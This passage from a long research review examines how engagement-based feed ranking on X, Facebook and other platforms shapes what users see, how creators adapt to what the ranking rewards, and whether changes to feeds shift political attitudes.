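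But the improvement came almost entirely from removing tweets the reader disagreed with. The new feed had fewer tweets from the opposing side and fewer attacks on the reader's own side, but about as many attacks on the opposing side as before. Readers' feelings about the two sides didn't differ significantly between this feed and Twitter's. So a platform that asked people what they wanted might give them a calmer feed that agreed with them more.

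The result complicates the idea that engagement exploits reflexes people would overrule on reflection. On Facebook, Agan and colleagues found that engagement ranking increased how much people saw from others of their own race or religion, while ranking by stated preference reduced it. The pattern was reversed for politics, and Milli and colleagues suggest that people's preference for their own political side may be partly deliberate. Anyone who equates what is good with what people say they want has to accept that some people will say they want one-sided politics.

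Changing how ties are broken may be an easy fix. When the researchers broke ties by choosing the less hostile tweet instead of choosing at random, the feed contained much less hostility to the opposing side and didn't show readers more from their own side. The original feed was also limited to 20 tweets, about half of them picked by Twitter's ranking, and these may have included few courteous posts from political opponents. A platform choosing from thousands of posts might find more that people would welcome.

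### Which values X's ranking promotes

A feed can get angrier without favouring any particular values. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, measured the values directly. In September and October 2024 they recruited 715 active American users of X, with quotas for ethnicity, gender and party, and surveyed their priorities among Schwartz's 19 values. A browser extension collected each person's "For You" feed and the posts from accounts they followed. A language model trained on human ratings labelled the values each post expressed, and the researchers estimated which values made a followed account's post more likely to reach the "For You" feed. They left out posts from accounts the person didn't follow.

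Schwartz groups the 19 values into four families. X's ranking most strongly favoured conservation, the family that includes tradition, conformity and security, with a coefficient of 0.133. It slightly favoured openness to change (0.034). It demoted self-enhancement, which includes power and achievement (−0.036), and self-transcendence, which includes caring for others and protecting nature (−0.054). Among single values, it favoured conformity to rules most and demoted caring most. These results agree with other evidence that X amplifies conservative content, including the experiment in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026). They also agree with *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), which found that feeds ranked by users' own values look very different from engagement-driven ones.

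The researchers then compared each person's ranking of values with the rankings in what they followed, what X amplified and what they engaged with. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is +1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. The accounts people followed matched their values fairly well, with a correlation of 0.302 and no difference between the parties. What X amplified from those same accounts had an average correlation of −0.150 with people's values.

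| Correlation with the user's own values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| What X amplified | −0.229 | −0.041 |
| What X amplified, in the replication | −0.199 | +0.037 |
| What users believed X amplified | +0.031 | +0.162 |
| Posts they liked | +0.254 | +0.222 |
| Posts they reposted | +0.408 | +0.284 |
| Posts they replied to | −0.070 | +0.056 |

The preregistered replication confirmed the result for Democrats and the gap between the parties, but the correlation for Republicans was slightly positive. The safest reading is that X amplified values that conflicted with Democrats' values and were only weakly related to Republicans' values. Users in both parties thought the feed matched their values better than it did.

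Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies lead the ranking to show users more posts they disagree with. People like and repost things that fit their values, but they also reply to argue. X's 2023 formula weighted predicted replies heavily, so a user who argued with a post might get more posts of the same kind, reply to those too, and get still more. The researchers think Democrats are especially prone to this loop because posts expressing Republican values account for much of the engagement on X and give Democrats more to argue with.

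The evidence for the loop is thin. It rests on 961 likes, reposts and replies by 149 people. Only 6.8 percent of these, about 65, were replies, and they were divided between two parties. The researchers say the mechanism still needs an experimental test. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), the university's account of the study, overstates the finding by saying that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with. The likes and reposts in the table, which made up more than nine-tenths of the engagement, suggest the opposite.

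A simpler explanation is that X's ranking favors the same values for everyone. The amplification coefficients appear to describe the sample as a whole, and a feed that promoted tradition and security to all users would match Republicans' values better than Democrats' even if nobody replied to posts. Demoting caring would lower the correlation for both parties, since people in most countries rank benevolence at or near the top in Schwartz's surveys. Timing may also matter because the researchers collected the feeds just before a presidential election, when posts about public order and security may have been unusually engaging.

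A ranking bias shared across users would matter more for cultural selection than a feedback loop specific to each user. If each user gets more of whatever that user argues with, different users see different provocations, and the effects on the culture could partly cancel out. They would not cancel out in this way if the ranking showed everyone more content expressing tradition and less expressing caring.

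### X's answer

Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, responded to the study in August 2026. As 404 Media reported in *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), he confirmed that the feed had favoured replies but said it no longer did. He said the model's reply predictions had been the largest cause of "ragebait", posts that make people angry, and that the company knew angry replies were causing people to see more of it. In July, X gave predicted replies a "15x boost" for posts by friends, which Bier said reduced ragebait roughly tenfold.

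The admission is probably better evidence for the reply loop than the 65 replies are, because X's staff could see what the reply predictor did across the whole platform.

X did make the change, which Hutchinson (2026) reported on July 13 in *X boosts the posts of users’ mutuals*. But the published code suggests a smaller boost than Bier's figure. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, confirms the August reply weight of 5, and Mick gives 20 for a reply between mutuals (people who follow each other). That is four times the ordinary weight, or 15 points more, so Bier's 15 looks like the number of points added rather than a multiplier.

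The boost also doesn't penalize provocation. It raises friends' posts, which push other posts down the feed. In the earlier example, the gardening guide scored 0.19 with the August weights and the provocative post scored 0.28. If a mutual wrote the guide, its score rises to 0.34. If a stranger wrote the provocative post, the discount for unfollowed accounts cuts its score to 0.21, and the guide ranks higher. But if a mutual wrote the provocative post too, it scores 1.03 and beats the guide by a wider margin than before. The change therefore helps when provocation comes from strangers but makes the problem worse when it comes from friends. It isn't clear that the change would have affected what Epstein and colleagues measured, since they looked only at posts from accounts people followed.

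Users noticed a difference. *twitter thoughts for you* (2026) reports that posts from followed accounts made up 37 percent of the first 300 items in one "For You" feed after the change, up from 27 percent in April. Others described feeds full of people they knew. None of this measures how angry the posts were, and Bier gave no data for the tenfold drop, but a repeat of the 2023 audit would settle the question.

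X has kept working on the problem. By December 2026, according to Mick, it had a label for posts that fish for replies. The label removes the points for predicted replies, although one of the switches that would activate this isn't in the public code. X had also built a 70 percent cut for strangers' posts that get many reposts or link clicks relative to their likes. The code's name for this is "negativity", and X had left it switched off.

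### Whether people simply prefer such posts

An experiment by George Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues, which one of them describes in ProMarket, tested part of a possible defense of the platforms, that people like this material and the algorithm only delivers it. In the summer of 2022, the experiment had 742 users of Facebook, X and YouTube install a browser extension, which hid toxic posts and comments from a randomly chosen group of them for six weeks. The extension hid anything that software predicted at least two in ten people would describe as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable.

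People who saw less toxicity used the platforms less. On Facebook they spent about 9 percent less time a day and saw and clicked fewer ads. Across the three platforms, an index of engagement fell slightly, by 0.054 standard deviations. Part of the lost time went to other platforms such as Reddit. Treated users' own posts were also less toxic, even though the extension never hid anything they wrote. The topics in their feeds stayed almost the same across 26 categories, so the effect doesn't seem to come from removing politics.

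One detail counts against the kind of fast personal loop that Epstein and colleagues describe. The treated users couldn't react to the posts the extension hid, so a model that learned quickly from each user's behaviour should have offered them fewer toxic posts over the weeks. The platforms kept offering the same amount. Perhaps six weeks was too short, or perhaps the models relied more on other people's reactions.

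The researchers also asked whether people were better off with toxic posts. In a survey experiment with 4,120 participants, those who saw more toxic posts were 18 percent more likely to click through to the comments. The researchers measured welfare by how much money participants wanted for reading similar posts later. The results on this measure were mixed, and some toxic posts made people worse off. People may click on a toxic post out of curiosity even if they would want more money to read another.

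Saying that people prefer a recommendation is ambiguous. *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* compared recommendations based on what people actually wanted with recommendations based on what they ideally wanted. People were more likely to choose the first kind and enjoyed it more. But they felt their time was less well spent and were less willing to pay for the service or use it again, which a platform that looked only at clicks would miss.

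The best evidence that the attraction to lower-quality news exists without any ranking comes from a study by Mohsen Mosleh, Jennifer Allen and David Rand, described in *New research uncovers a seemingly universal preference for lower-quality news* (Dolan, 2025). They collected nearly 11 million posts from January 2024 that contained links to news sites. The posts came from X, Bluesky, Mastodon, LinkedIn, Truth Social, Gab and GETTR. Quality scores for 11,520 sites combined ratings from fact-checkers, journalists and academics. The researchers compared each post only with others by the same user, so a large following couldn't distort the result.

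On all seven platforms, links to lower-quality sites drew more engagement. A user's posts linking to the worst sites got about 7 percent more engagement than the same user's posts linking to good ones, even after adjusting for the politics of the sources. On most of the platforms, ranking could explain part of this, since posts that more people see get more likes. But Mastodon shows posts in chronological order, so at least some of the attraction must come from the users.

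In the same data, links to high-quality sites were much more common than links to low-quality ones, though the low-quality links got more engagement per post. The study is observational, and it provides little evidence about video because it leaves out Facebook, Instagram and TikTok.

Its political results give another reason for caution in generalizing from X. Low-quality news had the advantage on every platform, but the politics of the news that drew the most engagement generally matched those of the platform's users, leaning right on Truth Social and left on Bluesky. X's feed may therefore favor tradition and security because of who uses X, and an engagement-ranked feed with different users might promote different values.

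### What ranking adds to what people bring

Users supply much of the bias themselves, through whom they follow and which posts they react to most strongly. A chronological feed reflects whom they follow but largely ignores their reactions. Engagement ranking gives more exposure to posts that draw reactions, which is why the 2023 audit found angrier posts in the ranked feed than among posts from accounts people had chosen to follow.

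The size of this effect depends partly on how strict the selection is. Suppose, as an invented example, that posts from poor sources average 0.05 standard deviations higher in predicted engagement than other posts, and that both kinds follow bell curves of the same width. The poor sources' posts are then about 14 percent more likely than others to reach the top 1 percent, and about 18 percent more likely to reach the top 0.1 percent. Strict ranking enlarges a slight preference, but the increase from a single pass is modest.

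Repetition could do more. Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio (2025), in *Ranking for Engagement*, built a mathematical model of a platform where people look for information about some fact, such as the net benefit of a vaccine. Each person starts with an imperfect estimate, and each news item contains another. Before clicking, people can tell only whether an item is broadly on their side, and they prefer to click on items that are. They also click more on items near the top. After reading, they may "highlight" an item by liking or sharing it, but only if it is close to their own view, and people with extreme views do this more readily. The platform ranks items by popularity:

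popularity = clicks + η × highlights

The number η (eta) is how many clicks one highlight is worth. Suppose a moderate report has 100 clicks and 5 highlights, and an extreme one has 60 clicks and 30 highlights. The moderate report leads 105 to 90 when η is 1, but the extreme report leads 120 to 110 when η is 2. The order switches at 1.6. Once the extreme report is on top, its position brings it more clicks, including some from people who would otherwise have read something else, and those clicks help keep it there.

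In the full model, raising η increases engagement, but it also pushes what people read towards the two extremes and, on average, further from the truth. Germano and colleagues call this "crowding-out the truth". The η that suits the platform is generally high enough to do harm. Personalizing the ranking, so that people with similar views have more influence on what each person sees, further increases engagement and polarization but has little effect on accuracy. The researchers suggest taxing each highlight to make a lower η more profitable, and say the tax could apply to politics but not entertainment.

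Much of the result follows from the assumption that people with extreme views highlight more. Earlier studies support this assumption, but it may not hold for most music and cookery, and the model would behave differently on subjects where it doesn't. Germano and colleagues checked the model against Facebook's "Meaningful Social Interactions" update of early 2018, which gave more weight to shares and reactions. In surveys from Italy and the United States, people who relied on the internet for political information, and on Facebook in particular, became more likely to report extreme positions after the update than people who didn't. Their affective polarization, the gap between their warmth towards their own political side and towards the other, also grew by comparison.

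This fits the model, but the comparison assumes that the two groups would otherwise have changed in the same way. Italy held a general election in March 2018, and the campaign may have had a different effect on people who followed politics online than on everyone else.

The model also complicates the case against replies. Epstein and colleagues blame arguments, because likes and reposts on X matched people's values. In the model, likes and shares cause the harm, because the people who give them most freely have extreme views. Both explanations could be right, since a post can suit the values of the person sharing it and still mislead the people who see it later. If so, a platform that moved weight from replies to shares would replace one bias with another. X's weights for August 2026 give 20 points for the predicted copying of a link. Antipov notes that this is 40 times the weight of a like,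 and it is also four times the weight of an ordinary reply. How this affects what spreads depends on who copies links and why, and on how creators respond once they know the weight. The model leaves creators out, since its news items stay the same however the platform ranks them.

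## How creators adapt to what the ranking rewards

A creator is anyone who posts, from a person with forty followers to a newspaper or a political party. Creators can see how their posts do, and many change what they make as a result. Suppose a cook posts one video about knife skills and another that mocks a rival's recipe. The ranking model predicts more replies to the second, so it is shown to more people and gets ten times the views. The cook notices and mocks somebody else in the next video. Other cooks copy the format, a few who made careful videos get discouraged and stop, and a year later the platform has more mockery and less about knife skills. This also affects people who never use a ranked feed but search for cooking videos, follow a few cooks in chronological order, or read a newspaper that reports the quarrels.

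When the cooks alter what they copy to suit the ranking, the change falls under transmission, the second term of the Price equation. It can add to the effect of selection by the ranking among finished posts.

Creators have good reasons to care about how much attention their posts get. *Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms* (2026) reports that people upload about 34 million videos to TikTok every day, competing for the same viewers. Payouts from platforms made up only 24.4 percent of creators' revenue in 2026. Creators also earn money from brand sponsorships and affiliate sales, so attention is valuable to them even when the platform doesn't pay for it.

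### What people learn from likes

Researchers ran the first large tests of the idea that likes train the people who receive them in 2021. In *A computational reward learning account of social media engagement*, Lindström, Bellander and colleagues (2021) compared posting to pressing a lever in a Skinner box, a cage in which psychologists reward an animal for each press. Animals press faster when rewards come faster, because they then miss more rewards by pausing. The researchers looked for the same pattern in just over a million posts by 4,168 people on Instagram and three forums about men's fashion, women's fashion and gardening. In their model, each person weighs the effort of posting again soon against the likes they miss by waiting.

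On Instagram, the gaps between a person's posts were about 18 percent (eight hours) shorter when likes had been coming in at a high rate than when the rate was low. On the forums, they were 8 to 18 percent shorter. The learning model described about 70 percent of the Instagram users better than a model in which people ignore likes. In an experiment, 176 people posted memes for 25 minutes, and the researchers gave them 0 to 9 likes per post in one half of the session and 10 to 19 in the other. People waited about 11 percent longer between posts in the half with fewer likes.

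These results cover only when people post, not whether they change what they post. The mix of content could still shift, because creators whose style the ranking favours would post more often than the rest. But the effect is small. On Instagram, a 1 percent rise in the reward rate was associated with gaps between posts that were only 0.34 percent shorter. People with many followers also seemed to value each like less, so the accounts with the largest audiences may be the least sensitive to likes.

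Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues, in *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*, also from 2021, studied how feedback affects what people post. They trained software on 26,000 tweets to recognize moral outrage, meaning anger, disgust or contempt at a perceived wrong, combined with blame or a wish to punish. They applied it to 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 users. About half of these users had tweeted about Brett Kavanaugh's confirmation to the US Supreme Court, and the others about a passenger whom United Airlines had forcibly removed from a plane. When a user's outrage drew twice as many likes and shares as usual, the user expressed 2 to 3 percent more outrage on the next day they tweeted. The estimate adjusts for how much the person tweeted, how many followers they had and how much feedback their other tweets received.

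The figure of 2 to 3 percent a day can't be compounded over a year, because it is for a doubling of feedback, and feedback can't keep doubling. The effect also shrank the longer a person had been tweeting. Brady and colleagues suggest that experienced users may have made their larger adjustments earlier, in which case the estimate understates the total, but the data can't confirm this.

Two experiments, with 120 participants each, tested whether likes and the tweets people see affect how often they post outrage. Participants scrolled through 12 tweets from a simulated network, then chose 30 times between posting an outraged political tweet and a neutral one. In the first experiment, outraged tweets earned more likes on average, and people chose them more often as the trials went on. Those who had scrolled through a mostly outraged feed tended to choose outrage on the first trial, before they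 had received any likes. In the second experiment, half the participants earned more likes for neutral tweets, and they learned to post them.

People pick up the tone of what they read as well as the tone that gets likes. This fits the browser-extension experiment, in which people who saw less toxicity also posted less of it. The neutral condition suggests that this learning isn't specific to outrage, and that people will learn a calm tone if it gets likes. Participants had an incentive to collect likes, so the experiments show that people can learn this way, but not how many would without that incentive. Brady and colleagues also measured only the expression of outrage, so people who have learned that it gets likes may not feel any more outraged.

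People seem to respond more reliably to approval than to disapproval. In both of Brady and colleagues' Twitter samples, better feedback than usual predicted more outrage, but worse feedback than usual predicted less outrage in only one sample. *The Language of Approval* (2025) cites research in which Reddit users who received many upvotes or awards went on to post things that got even more approval. Lindström and colleagues mention an earlier study in which people whose posts got bad ratings went on to write worse ones.

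Changing what a platform rewards can change what people share. In simulations of Facebook, some participants earned rewards for sharing interesting posts and others for sharing accurate ones. The first group shared more interesting posts, whether true or false, while the second learned to share accurate posts even when they were dull. Another version added a "Trust" button beside the Like button. People who received trusts shared more accurate posts and fewer false ones, and the effect was larger after 80 posts than after 16. But people who had been rewarded for sharing misinformation kept sharing more of it than others did after the rewards stopped. No major platform has adopted a Trust button, and political campaigns would have a reason to use one dishonestly.

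### When quality and clickbait rise together

Creators who learn from feedback also compete with each other. Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024), in *Clickbait vs. Quality*, modelled the competition as a game. Each creator makes one post and decides how much quality (q) to put into it and how many tricks (g), such as sensational wording. The platform then shows each user the most engaging post that the user would be willing to read, and the creator of that post receives a value of 1. In the simplest version:

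engagement = q + g

cost to the creator = q + γ × g

benefit to the user = q − g/t + α

Here γ (gamma) is how much work tricks take relative to quality. It lies between 0 and 1 because sensational wording takes less work than checking facts. t is the user's tolerance of tricks, and α (alpha) is the benefit of a post made with no effort. Users refuse any post with a benefit below zero.

The table shows how a creator can reach several levels of engagement with the least effort when γ = 0.1, t = 1 and α = 1.

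| Tricks (g) | Quality (q) | Engagement | Cost to creator | Benefit to user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.65 | 0 |
| 1.8 | 0.8 | 2.6 | 0.98 | 0 |

Creators use tricks first because they are cheap. Once the level of tricks, g, reaches 1, any more would make the user refuse the post unless the creator also added quality, so from there the two rise together. If a creator always chose the same combination of tricks and quality, a rival could win every user by doing slightly more. In equilibrium, creators therefore randomize over the whole range of combinations, up to a cost of 1, the value of winning.

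Immorlica and colleagues prove that, in equilibrium, posts with more tricks are at least as high in quality as posts with fewer, provided that all users tolerate tricks equally and tricks take creators some effort. If users' tolerance varies, this still holds among posts aimed at the same group of users, but it may not hold across the whole platform.

In the table, the more engaging posts are higher in quality but benefit users less, because the tricks take away more than the quality adds. With two creators and these numbers, the post a user sees gives them an average benefit of about 0.003. If the platform chose posts at random, creators would make no effort and the user would get a benefit of 1. Immorlica and colleagues prove that engagement ranking leaves users worse off than random choice whenever users are alike and α is positive. When users differ, either method can be better for them.

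Making tricks harder can also lower quality. In the example, raising γ from 0.1 to 0.5 cuts the average quality of the posts users see from about 0.52 to 0.14, because creators still need tricks to win and have less effort left for quality. Ranking by quality would give 0.67. Immorlica and colleagues infer that platforms might improve quality by publishing their formulas, as Twitter did, because creators would waste less effort working out what the formulas reward. They show that when tolerance varies widely enough, ranking by quality can produce more engagement than ranking by engagement.

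All of this depends on users refusing posts that aren't worth their time. The experiments on toxic posts suggest that people often click on things that do them no good, and Immorlica and colleagues acknowledge that real users can't always judge a post before reading it. If users in the example never refused a post, creators would have no reason to add quality and could reach an engagement of 10 by putting their whole budget into tricks.

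The model's test on real data is weak. Immorlica and colleagues used ratings that Milli and colleagues had collected from 1,730 Twitter users. They used the tweet author's anger as a measure of tricks and the number of likes as a measure of quality. The correlation between anger and likes was 0.131 in the ranked feed and 0.086 in the chronological one. But likes are a kind of engagement, so the result may only mean that angry tweets get slightly more likes.

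### Facebook's 2018 change

In January 2018 Facebook announced that it would rank posts to promote "meaningful social interactions", which it presented as a shift towards friends and family and away from brands and publishers. The new formula gave more weight to how likely a post was to draw likes, emojis and comments (Stars and Stripes, 2021). Germano and colleagues used surveys to study the change's effect on readers, while internal documents leaked in 2021 describe how it affected the people writing the posts.

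Facebook's researchers found that publishers and political parties were shifting their posts towards outrage and sensationalism because these drew comments and reactions, according to reporting quoted in Political Wire's *Memos Show How Facebook Rewarded Outrage and Toxicity* (2021). Newser's *Facebook Tweaked Its News Feed, Saw 'Unhealthy Side Effects'* describes a 2019 internal report in which parties in the European Union, Taiwan and India complained that the change to the News Feed had "forced them to skew negative". Jonah Peretti, the head of BuzzFeed, said that the posts now going viral were junk science and disturbing news, and that staff felt "pressure to make bad content".

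The Wall Street Journal (2021) reported that some European parties told Facebook they had shifted their policy positions to do better on the platform. This is more serious than a change in tone, which a party can limit to Facebook, because a new policy affects every voter, including those who have never used the platform. If the parties were telling the truth, this is the clearest known case of ranking changing what everyone is offered.

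The change in ranking may explain less of the parties' negative campaigning than they claimed. They wanted Facebook to alter the formula, and blaming it gave them an excuse. The internal report didn't name the parties, so outsiders can't compare their posts or manifestos from before and after the change. Many of the parties also faced populist rivals in those years, and the complaints collected by Facebook's staff don't show what they would have done under the old ranking. The documents are good evidence that creators noticed the change and believed they had to respond to it, but not of how large the response was.

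Data from outside the company point the same way but have the same problem. About 14 months after the change, Nieman Lab reported figures from the tracking firm NewsWhip showing that articles about abortion, religion and guns had risen and that the "angry" reaction dominated many pages, but cautioned that this might have happened anyway. Kevin Reuning and co-authors found that total shares of local Republican parties' posts roughly doubled relative to those of local Democratic parties in the first half of 2019, although the Democrats posted more. The shift came towards the end of 2018, many months after Facebook's announcement, and Engadget's *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say* notes that the researchers found it hard to be sure of the cause. Shaw adds that the update also favoured reshares from people who were socially and ideologically close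 to the user. Creators therefore faced a more like-minded audience as well as a new formula, and either could have helped partisan posts spread.

Earlier changes to Facebook's ranking had a more encouraging result. In December 2013 and August 2014, the company gave more exposure to high-quality news and less to uninformative posts. In *Algorithmic selection and supply of political news on Facebook*, Garz and Szucs (2023) found that the political viewpoints in each German newspaper's posts became less concentrated in response, by about half a standard deviation. This fits the experiments in which people learned to post neutral tweets when those earned more likes.

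Facebook has since reduced civic content in feeds and stopped recommending political groups, as *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) recounts. If the parties had been forced to skew negative, some should have softened afterwards. Checking whether they did would test the claim better than rereading the memos.

### Why experiments on users can miss a change in supply

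Clementson (2026) argues in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe* that research has concentrated on whether feeds change their readers and neglected how they change the messages available. Experiments during the 2020 US election altered people's Facebook and Instagram feeds for three months without measurably changing several political attitudes, but a later experiment on X shifted some opinions. Clementson calls engagement ranking a "selection environment" in which posters learn what spreads, which gradually changes the supply of messages. On this view, feeds could seriously harm the shared supply of information even if their effects on individual readers are small or mixed.

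Experiments that give some users a chronological feed and leave the others with the ranked one miss the effect of creators' adaptation. Both groups read posts by the same creators, who still write for the ranked feed because nearly all of their audience uses it. Suppose, for illustration, that years of adaptation have made the average post 0.3 standard deviations angrier, and that ranking adds another 0.4 by choosing among existing posts. The experiment would detect the 0.4 but miss the 0.3, because both groups are exposed to it.

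This is a sound criticism of what short experiments can measure, and it also applies to the 2023 Twitter audit, but it doesn't show that the missing effect is large. The same argument could be used to explain away null results even if there were no effect, so the effect on supply needs its own evidence. The evidence so far is mainly a learning effect of a few percent, the Facebook documents and some before-and-after comparisons. A platform could get much better evidence by changing the ranking for a whole country with its own language, leaving it unchanged in a similar country, and tracking for a year or two what creators in both countries post.

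Writing about the Facebook and Instagram experiments, the political scientist Munger similarly argued that the feedback audiences give to producers is by far the largest effect of social media. Munger also thinks platforms like people to believe their algorithms are powerful, because advertisers pay for that power. If creators learn mostly from audiences, a platform with a chronological feed and a like button would train them in much the same way as one with a ranked feed. But Brady and colleagues point out that ranking determines how many people see a post, which affects how many likes it can get. Creators who think they are learning what their audience enjoys are therefore partly learning which posts the algorithm showed.

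### Posting for reasons other than reach

In *The cultural ecology of social media*, Acerbi (2026) argues that people post to look competent or funny, to show which group they belong to, and to join in with what others are doing. The information that spreads is often a by-product, so Acerbi doubts that its spread is the right place to start. On the BBC's website, for instance, stories about accidents and disasters were the most read, but people mostly shared stories about social welfare, science and technology, apparently because these reflected well on them. Acerbi likewise treats moral outrage more as a badge people wear for their own side than as an attempt to persuade anyone.

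Acerbi also objects to treating ideas as copies that multiply. Between 2009 and 2011, before Facebook had a share button, users pasted a message saying that nobody should die because they can't afford health care. More than 470,000 people posted it word for word. But across the memes in the same research, about 11% of copies differed from the original. If each round of copying changed that many, fewer than a third of the copies would still match the original after ten rounds. Some versions of the health care message were jokes, such as one about people who can't afford beer, and others opposed taxes and government spending.

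Platforms and the communities on them reward different things. Political groups on X reward partisan and moralized posts, but archaeologists on X do better with good news and professional achievements than with confrontation. LinkedIn users have professional reputations to protect, and seem to post less misinformation. This variety may be why models that predict engagement from a post's content explain at most about 10 to 20 percent of the variation in the studies that report it. Engagement is therefore a very noisy signal of what the ranking rewards, and creators who learn from it will sometimes draw the wrong conclusions.

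None of this refutes the selection account, and Acerbi doesn't claim it does. Acerbi describes attention as a goal that serves all the others, accepts that people adjust their posts to the feedback they get, and writes that platforms have "distinct selective pressures". Someone who posts to impress a group still needs the group to see the post. Selection also doesn't require exact copying. The Price equation allows for changes in transmission, and the changes creators make to rank well push in the same direction as the ranking.

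The answer to what gets selected does change. In the health care example, the opinion survived in the hundreds of thousands of exact copies, but some of the altered versions used the same sentence pattern to make a joke or argue for the opposite side, so the format spread further than the opinion. If that is typical, feeds select formats, tones and signs of group membership more strongly than opinions, let alone values. The archaeologists suggest a second revision, which is that engagement ranking's effects on culture should differ between communities, because it favours whatever a particular audience responds to. A general drift towards outrage is then likely only where outrage already earns approval.

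Acerbi's account also implies that creators who live on advertising should follow engagement numbers more closely than people who post for friends, while those who live on subscriptions should follow their subscribers' tastes instead. Researchers could check this. Acerbi thinks paid creators are probably a minority but may get a disproportionate share of the views. If so, the supply of content could change a great deal while most people keep posting much as before.

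## Effects of feeds on political attitudes and polarization

Most of the evidence on whether content changes attitudes, the first step of the fourth premise, comes from politics. Researchers randomly assign some people a different feed, leave the others with their usual one, and ask both groups the same questions a few weeks or months later.

### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

The largest of these experiments took place around the 2020 American presidential election, when Meta let outside academics change users' feeds on Facebook and Instagram. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) studied about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users who had agreed to take part. A random sample of them got a chronological feed for three months, while the rest kept the ranked one.

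According to Princeton SPIA's *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023), the university's account of the project, people switched to the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook, they also saw less uncivil and hateful content, and more content from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences. But their answers to questions about political issues, feelings towards the two parties and political knowledge didn't differ significantly from those of people who kept the ranked feed.

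Other experiments in the project had similar results. When researchers removed all reshared posts from some people's Facebook feeds, those people saw much less political news, including less from untrustworthy sources. Their political attitudes didn't change, but they knew less about the news, because more of the reshared content came from trustworthy sources than from untrustworthy ones. The Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?* reports that showing people fewer posts from politically like-minded sources didn't change their attitudes either.

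Later researchers have had to explain these results. If engagement ranking changes political attitudes, turning it off for three months during an election campaign might be expected to change them too. The experiments were large enough that small samples probably don't explain the lack of a detected effect.

### The dispute over Meta's emergency changes

During the experiment, Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to Facebook's ranking, meant to limit false claims of voter fraud after the election. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that these changes altered the comparison group's feed, and that Guess and colleagues hadn't reported them. For part of the time, the chronological feed was therefore being compared with a ranked feed that had unusually little misinformation.

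Guess and colleagues found 40.9 percent less untrustworthy content in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. Using a different Meta dataset, Bagchi and colleagues estimated that untrustworthy outlets' share of news views fell by about 24 percent after the election. They concluded that the emergency changes may explain a considerable part of the difference between the feeds.

A rough calculation suggests that the emergency changes don't account for all of the difference between the feeds. If the chronological feed had 100 units of untrustworthy content, the ranked feed had 59. Undoing a 24 percent cut would raise the 59 to 78, which is still 22 percent below the chronological feed. The correction should be smaller, because the election came almost halfway through the experiment. But false claims about the election may have surged at the same time, in which case the emergency changes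 cut untrustworthy content by more than 24 percent. The two teams also defined untrustworthy sources differently.

The dispute is mostly about what people saw. People with the chronological feed saw more untrustworthy content than the comparison group, yet their attitudes didn't change. Nobody can know whether the comparison group would have answered differently after three months with Facebook's ordinary ranking.

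A later paper from the same project, *Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues, 2026), tested the effect of cutting people's exposure to sources that repeatedly published misinformation by about 70 percent. The reduction had no measurable effect on their attitudes or beliefs, even among people who had previously seen a lot of content from these sources.

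In UTS's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026), the misinformation researcher Marian-Andrei Rizoiu calls the study good science but notes that it removed only about three of the 250 posts a Facebook user viewed each day. The experiment could only remove posts from sources that Meta's fact-checkers had caught at least twice. Rizoiu also notes that the project's independent evaluator had described its relationship with Meta as "independence by permission". The academics did have the final say over what they wrote, and Meta could refuse their proposals only for legal, privacy or practical reasons.

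Removing three posts in 250 is a much weaker test of the fourth premise than replacing the whole ranking. But it does show that the popular idea that people's politics change because their feeds are full of lies doesn't fit the typical American user in 2020. Sources of misinformation supplied only 1.1 percent of what the median Facebook user saw. For the most exposed 2.5 percent of users, they supplied roughly 60 percent of the political and social content from pages and groups, and the estimates for heavy consumers are less precise.

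### Turning X's ranking on and off

The Meta experiments turned ranking off for people who were used to it. Gauthier and colleagues also studied the effect of turning it on. They did not need X's help because the platform lets users choose between the ranked "For You" feed and the chronological "Following" feed. In the summer of 2023, they recruited active American users through the polling company YouGov, randomly assigned each of them to one of the two feeds, and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 people who completed the final survey, about 85 percent said they had kept to the assigned feed always or most of the time.

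Before the experiment, 76 percent of the participants used the ranked feed and 24 percent used the chronological one. Random assignment therefore produced four groups.

| Outcome | Stayed chronological | Chronological to ranked | Stayed ranked | Ranked to chronological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy priorities shared with Republicans | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
| Considered the investigations of Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
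| Held a negative view of Ukraine's president | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
| Followed any conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

People who switched to the ranked feed moved to the right on all these measures, compared with people who stayed on the chronological one. They gave higher priority to issues such as inflation, immigration and crime. They also used X more, scoring 0.14 standard deviations higher on an index of engagement. People who switched from the ranked feed to the chronological one hardly differed from those who kept the ranked feed, and the small fall in their engagement wasn't statistically significant.

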